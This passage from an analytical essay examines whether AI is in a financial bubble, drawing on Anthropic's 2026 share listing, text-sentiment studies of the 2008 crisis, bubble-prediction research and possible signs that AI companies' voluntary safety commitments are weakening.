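The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues, much as the AI Now Institute does, that alarm about AI benefits the labs. An investor might reason that a technology able to threaten humanity must also be able to earn a fortune.

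Anthropic's prospectus counts against the strong version of the argument, in which labs spread alarm to raise money. A prospectus is where a company tries hardest to attract capital, so if warning of danger helped sell shares, Anthropic should have put it at the centre of its pitch. It mostly discussed the danger in the section that the law requires, and Mowshowitz thought the company had tried to sound ordinary.

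The warnings didn't frighten investors away. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, after first planning to sell 825 million at $70 to $78. It raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But rapidly growing revenue could explain the demand, and nobody can know what the shares would have sold for without the warnings.

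A weaker version of the argument has better support, some of it from Amodei. He wrote in November that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of its responsible practices. Those practices matter to them because they believe AI is dangerous, so the belief helps Anthropic compete for staff. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a commentary on one of his earlier essays, rejects the idea that he stokes fear to protect his market position and attributes his warnings to a sense of duty. That is an impression of his character, and he could feel a duty to give warnings that also help his company.

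### What the share price can and cannot show

Commentators could find support for almost any view of Anthropic in its first seven days of trading.

| Date | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 | Offer price |
| 19 November | Just over $97 | First day's close |
| 24 November | $81.91 | Close, after a low of $75.61 |
| 27 November | About $91.50 | Close, calculated from the next day's reported rise |
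| 30 November | $98.85 | Early trading after Amodei's essay |

Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) gives the first close, and Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) gives the prices for 24 November. The shares had briefly reached $115. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for the fall on 24 November.

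Buyers at the offer price had therefore lost money as of 24 November, but by the morning of 30 November they were 19 per cent ahead. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that relays a Reuters report, linked that morning's rise of about 8 per cent to Amodei's announcement. More than half of the recovery from $81.91 had happened before that rise. An 8 per cent move is also hard to interpret in a share that had recently fallen 13 per cent in a day for no obvious reason.

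If investors had expected the slowdown to seriously damage Anthropic, its share price should have fallen. Shares in the founding members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance fell about 2 per cent when the banks made their promise. The rise in Anthropic's shares is weak evidence that investors thought the slowdown would cost the company little, or that they expected a law to impose it on rivals too.

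## Signs that a narrative is breaking

A share price is a poor guide to what investors believe. David Tuckett and the computer scientist Rickard Nyman have looked for more direct evidence in what people in finance write. If a group has entered a divided state, anxious words should become rarer in its writing even though the reasons for anxiety remain, then return quickly when the narrative breaks.

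### Counting excitement and anxiety

Their main measure, relative sentiment, is the balance between words of excitement and words of anxiety. Nyman, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *News and narratives in financial systems*, a study written partly by Bank of England staff, used two lists of about 150 ordinary English words. The excitement list includes "ideal", "impress" and "encouraging", and the anxiety list includes "jitter", "eroding" and "distrusted". For each month's texts they calculated

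(excitement words − anxiety words) / length of the texts in characters

Suppose one month's news has a million characters, with 900 excitement words and 600 anxiety words. The score is 300 per million characters. A year later, the same amount of news has 880 excitement words and 380 anxiety words, so the score is 500. Excitement has fallen slightly, so the whole rise comes from the drop in anxiety. These numbers are invented, but anxiety also varied more than excitement in the real texts.

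The method is crude, since it counts "not anxious" as anxious. Nyman and colleagues tested this by ignoring any listed word that closely followed a word such as "not" or "never", and the new series had a 0.99 correlation with the old one. A different pair of word lists gave a correlation of 0.84. A harder problem is that journalists can report excitement without feeling it, so the score is a better measure of the stories in circulation than of anyone's state of mind.

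The second measure shows how far writers concentrate on a few topics. A program groups articles that use similar words, puts each article in one group, and calculates the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of articles in topic i. The table shows three invented ways of dividing 1,000 articles, using natural logarithms.

| Articles in each topic | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 1.39 |
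| 700, 100, 100, 100 | 0.94 |
| 500, 500 | 0.69 |

Entropy falls when one topic grows at the expense of the others or when there are fewer topics. Nyman and colleagues call low entropy "consensus", but entropy measures how attention is spread across topics, not whether people agree. A thousand articles with conflicting views on a single topic would have an entropy of zero.

### The years before the 2008 crisis

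Nyman and colleagues measured relative sentiment in Reuters news from London between 1996 and 2014, about 6,100 articles a month, and in the Bank of England's internal daily market commentary between 2000 and 2010. They calculated entropy for the Reuters articles only. The table compares the main turning points with the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008.

| Texts | Change | Date | Months before Lehman failed |
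|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, all topics | Entropy dropped to a lower level | March 2006 | 30 |
| Reuters, sentences mentioning property | Relative sentiment peaked | Late 2006 | About 21 |
| Reuters, all topics | Relative sentiment fell more than 3 standard deviations below its boom average | June 2007 | 15 |
| Bank of England commentary | The same | January 2008 | 8 |

Measuring from Lehman's failure makes the drops look like earlier warnings than they were, because credit markets had already frozen in mid-2007. The drop in the Reuters series came at about the same time as that freeze, and the drop in the Bank's own commentary came months later.

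Nobody could have identified the two earlier dates at the time, although they look more useful. The statistical test that found the March 2006 break used the whole series, including the years after the crisis, and a peak is only recognisable once the series has fallen. An analyst in 2005 would have seen high sentiment and little anxiety. That was a fair reason for concern, but sentiment had been high since 2003 and stayed high until 2007.

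Entropy was also ambiguous. Attention was most concentrated in mid-2007, when the largest group of articles was about weak credit and economic uncertainty. Low entropy can therefore reflect a shared worry, and it suggests a shared conviction only when anxiety is also low. A later version of *News and Narratives in Financial Systems* (Nyman, Kapadia and Tuckett, 2021) used a new machine-learning method and found growing consensus before the crisis, but it studied the same crisis, so it was not a new test.

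Relative sentiment has passed one forecasting test that used only information available at the time. Nyman and colleagues predicted monthly changes in an American index of consumer confidence from the wording of brokers' reports. Their forecasts explained 49 per cent of the variation, compared with 11 per cent for economists' consensus forecasts. However, they made only 15 forecasts, and predicting next month's confidence is much easier than predicting a crash.

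They left open how well their measures separate real warnings from false alarms, which matters a lot when crashes are rare. Suppose a measure gives a warning before 80 per cent of crashes, but also in 20 per cent of the periods when no crash follows. If crashes follow in 14 per cent of all periods, the measure will give a correct warning in 11.2 per cent of periods and a false one in 17.2 per cent, so only 39 per cent of its warnings will be right.

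### News about Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae, which the US government founded and later privatised, was one of the largest financiers of American mortgages when the government took it over in late summer 2008. *Tracking phantastic objects* (Tuckett, Smith and Nyman, 2014) examined whether earlier news about the company showed signs of a divided state. Nyman's doctoral thesis, *An Algorithmic Investigation of Conviction Narrative Theory* (2015), describes the study in detail.

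The Fannie Mae score is the number of excitement words minus the number of anxiety words in all sentences mentioning the company in Reuters' English-language archive, divided by the number of those sentences. The series is smoothed, with each month's value made up of 90 per cent the previous value and 10 per cent the new figure. Between April 2005 and February 2007 the score rose by 0.039, a net gain of roughly four excitement words per hundred sentences.

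To see whether such a rise was unusual, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random samples of sentences from all the news of the same period. None showed as large a rise. The result was the same when they sampled only from articles that mentioned Fannie Mae. This puts the odds of a rise this large by chance at about 1 in 10,000 or lower. The thesis gives odds of 1 in 100,000, which is lower than 10,000 samples can establish.

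Fannie Mae depended on the housing market, and sentiment in news about the company usually rose and fell with an index of house prices in ten American cities. But for about 14 months before the crisis, house prices levelled off or fell while the news about Fannie Mae became even less anxious. This is close to what the theory calls a divided state, because the bad news was public but the coverage did not reflect it.

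Some of the anxiety about Fannie Mae may have faded because the company reached a settlement in 2006 over accounting violations that regulators had exposed in 2004, so journalists had good reason to sound calmer about it regardless of house prices.

Someone tracking both series in 2006 could have seen the gap open, since house prices were published with a delay of about two months. But Nyman states that he and his colleagues chose the company and the period knowing what had happened. They did not count how many other companies showed a similar gap and came to no harm. The collapse in sentiment came too late to serve as a warning, at the start of the fourth quarter of 2008, after the government had stepped in. Smoothing added to the delay, because with a weight of 10 per cent on each new month, a lasting change takes about seven months to show half its size.

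Nyman also applied the method to emails from Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. In emails about two favoured projects, selling energy to Californian consumers and delivering broadband, one of the most important groups of staff showed a significantly different emotional pattern from everyone else. Internal messages may therefore reveal a divided state that news reports miss. But researchers could read Enron's emails only because the company had failed, and nobody outside the frontier labs has comparable access to their internal messages.

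### Crashes after sharp price rises

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics, has argued that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles before they burst. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on American industries between 1928 and 2012. They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a rise of 50 per cent over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump.

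They found 40 cases and defined a crash as a fall of 40 per cent or more from any point in the following two years. By that standard, 21 crashed and 19 did not. They repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with industries in other countries.

| Rise over two years, absolute and relative to the market | American cases | Crashed | Cases elsewhere | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
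| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

For comparison, the chance of a crash in any two-year period was 14 per cent for American industries and 24 per cent for the others, so a steep rise is a real warning. But the 80 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from 12 crashes in 15 cases, and the cases are not independent. In the list of 40, for example, the internet boom appears as four separate industries.

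Greenwood and colleagues then asked what distinguished the rises that ended in a crash. The table gives the American averages at the moment each industry first crossed the 100 per cent threshold.

| Feature | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Change in volatility rank over the past year (scale of 0 to 100) | +9 | −3 |
| Companies that had issued shares in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| Acceleration | 123 points | 91 points |
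| Extra return on the industry's younger companies | +5 points | −2 points |
| Sales growth | 29% | 23% |

Acceleration is the two-year return minus the first year's return. An industry that doubles over two years at a steady pace gains 41 per cent in the first year, so its acceleration is 59. One that stays flat for a year and then doubles has an acceleration of 100. The difference in the table is partly because the industries that crashed had risen further in total, by an average of 172 per cent against 141 per cent for the others. But a larger share of their gain also came in the second year, 71 per cent compared with 64 per cent.

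The difference in sales growth between the two groups was not statistically significant, and heavy trading did not distinguish them either. Almost all of these industries had rising sales and a lot of trading. Fast-growing revenue in AI, such as Nvidia's, is therefore weaker reassurance than it seems.

With eleven features tested on only 40 cases, some would look important by luck. Under a strict correction for this, a feature needs a t-statistic (the size of a difference relative to its margin of error) of about 3.0. Acceleration reached 2.99, while volatility and share issuance fell short. Under a more lenient correction, at least five features still helped to predict returns. In the other countries, acceleration and volatility again clearly separated the crashes from the other cases, but share issuance did so only weakly.

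### Why a warning gives no date

Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after crossing the 100 per cent threshold, the 40 American industries matched the market almost exactly. Investors who sold at the threshold avoided some large losses but missed some large gains, and on average did no better.

Even in the 21 cases that did crash, prices rose another 30 per cent on average after the warning and took about six months to peak. Coal shares fell as soon as they crossed the threshold in June 2008, but computer hardware shares kept rising for 17 months after crossing it in March 1999. A sceptic who bet against hardware shares that March might well have run out of money before the crash.

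Even a strong warning is hard to act on. If a crash has an 80 per cent chance of happening within 24 months, and the risk is the same each month, the chance in any one month is only about 6.5 per cent. Someone who predicts every month that the crash will come that month will usually be wrong.

Conviction narrative theory suggests one reason the delay is irregular. Tuckett and Nikolic stress that investors have to guess at one another's opinions. An investor with serious doubts can therefore sensibly stay invested for as long as others seem convinced, and a small event may be enough to make them all check whether the others still are. A predicted date for the break also couldn't stay reliable, because investors who believed it would sell beforehand.

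One family of models nevertheless includes a date. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a 2026 evaluation of whether AI is in a bubble, sets out the standard version:

log p = A + τ^m × [B + C cos(ω log τ − φ)]

Here p is the price and τ is the time left until a critical date. As that date approaches, the price climbs faster and swings more often. But *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) explains that the theory concerns the rising risk of a crash and does not fix its timing. The formula has seven unknowns, including the critical date, and researchers have long found them difficult to estimate reliably.

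### Bubble measures applied to AI

Price tests give conflicting results about AI. A common test looks for explosive growth, in which each rise tends to produce a larger one. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) applied it to the Nasdaq from January 1975 to December 2025 and found explosive growth in the last phase of the internet boom but none between 2020 and 2025. Basele and colleagues, whom the paper cites, had used the same test and found explosive growth in the Nasdaq and seven large technology companies. The result evidently depends on which shares and period are tested.

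*Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the standard bubble tests, which assume that the size of price swings stays the same over time. Shares such as Nvidia and Broadcom go through calm and volatile periods, and tests that don't account for this can give a false positive when volatility jumps.

The Nasdaq would not have triggered Greenwood and colleagues' warning either. It nearly doubled between October 2022 and early 2025, but their rule requires a doubling within two years and a lead of 100 percentage points over the market. Individual groups of AI shares may have qualified. The Nasdaq's 17 per cent fall in autumn 2026 was well short of a crash by the same rule.

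Some researchers now look for bubbles by combining prices with text. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes a method by Cao and colleagues (2025) that adds sentiment scores and a hype index to the price formula and uses a neural network to estimate how likely a bubble is. This suits AI, where excitement affects hiring and funding as well as share prices. But a model with so many parts can fit past bubbles closely and still fail on the next one.

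The Fannie Mae method would be simple to repeat for AI. One could collect sentences about data centres, calculate their relative sentiment, and compare it with token prices or the labs' revenue. But words such as "fears" and "threatening" appear in articles about lost jobs and catastrophes as well as in articles about lost money, so the anxiety count could stay high while investors had no doubts about their returns. A useful measure would separate these two kinds of worry, which a plain word list cannot do.

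### Early and late signs in the AI boom

Past cases suggest two groups of signs. Early signs show that a story has become fragile. For example, doubt faded from the news about Fannie Mae, Newsweek mocked The Economist for warning of a bubble in 1998, and inexperienced venture capitalists crowded into internet companies. These conditions can last for years. Late signs, which appear when people with money stop accepting the story, leave much less time.

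| Sign | January 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early: nobody voices doubt | Absent. Executives were already answering worries about overspending | Absent. In October, 23% of fund managers called an AI bubble the biggest risk |
| Early: people dismiss bad news | Partly present. Spending plans recovered within two weeks | Partly present. Companies kept their plans, but investors sold |
| Early: novices buy | Little sign. Most frontier labs were private | Unclear. Anyone could buy Anthropic's shares, but it is not known who did |
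| Late: companies withdraw listings | Not evident | Present. SB Energy, Firmus and AirTrunk delayed or withdrew |
| Late: borrowing costs more | Not evident. The largest companies still paid mostly from earnings | Present. A loan for an Oracle data centre traded at about 90 cents on the dollar |
| Late: companies cut spending plans | Absent. Alphabet and Amazon announced increases | Absent among the largest companies |

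The late signs distinguish the two episodes better than the early ones do. In January 2025 share prices plunged, but lenders and builders carried on, and prices recovered. In autumn 2026 two of the three late signs appeared, both in September, a few weeks before the Nasdaq peaked. Trouble with loans and listings may be the most practical warning of the six signs, though one episode is weak evidence for that.

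Spending cuts are likely to come last, as they did in the Railway Mania, because a half-built data centre, like a half-built railway, earns little. Steady spending plans in December 2026 are therefore weak evidence that executives still believe the narrative.

Withdrawn listings can also be misleading. Anthropic listed successfully in the same autumn as the withdrawals. Investors were rejecting developers with large debts and little income, which a count of failed listings would not have shown.

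### Signs that a safety commitment is weakening

No one has built a measure like relative sentiment for safety commitments. The following list is inferred from the few cases in this history, and nobody has tested it as a predictor.

| Sign | Case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A new or wider competitor clause | Anthropic, October 2024 | It withdrew its pause pledge 16 months later |
| | OpenAI, April 2025 | No known use of the clause. It paused some training 16 months later |
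| "Will" becomes "aim to" | Some banks replaced "commitment" with "ambition" | Several large banks later weakened their climate policies |
| Missed reports | Mistral and Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline | Neither had a framework almost 16 months later |
| Lost staff or budget | OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked the computing power it expected | Its leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded it |
| No outside enforcer | The chemical industry's Responsible Care | Members cut pollution no faster than other companies |

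The two competitor clauses show how uncertain these signs are, since one company later dropped its pledge and the other slowed down, at least for a while. A clause shows that a company has thought about dropping its pledge, and it makes doing so easier, but it does not show that the company will.

A company can weaken a promise by moving it out of its own commitments, which is harder to spot than a softer verb. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still contains firm commitments, but it turned strong security against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry. Someone counting how often "will" appears could miss that change. It is better to check what happened to each promise from the old version.

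Missed reports deserve more attention than their importance suggests, because publishing a report is usually the easiest promise for a company to keep. A company that fails to do so is unlikely to keep a harder one. A report that is missing without explanation is more worrying than one that arrives late with an apology. Anthropic, for example, finished one round of tests three days late and disclosed the delay itself, which is hardly evidence that its policy was failing.

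Safety teams' losses of staff and computing power are probably the most informative sign, since they show what a company does with scarce resources. They are also the hardest to see in time. The public learned about the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power only when its leaders resigned, by which point the team was finished. If companies regularly published figures on the staff and computing power assigned to safety, outsiders could see these losses sooner, and the figures would not reveal how the companies' models work.

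Unlike the other signs, the lack of an outside enforcer is present from the first day, so it can help explain why a promise failed but cannot show when one is about to fail. It also cannot separate strong voluntary commitments from weak ones, since no law enforces any of them. It is useful only in comparison with promises that have an enforcer, such as the safety standards of American nuclear plants.

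The list of signs draws on every case in the table, so none of those cases can confirm it. A fair test would be to record which signs are now present at each of the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025, then check two years later which promises they had kept. Companies that showed the signs but kept their promises would matter as much as the failures, just as the 19 industries that did not crash were essential to Greenwood and colleagues' results. With only 12 companies, even a clear pattern could be luck.
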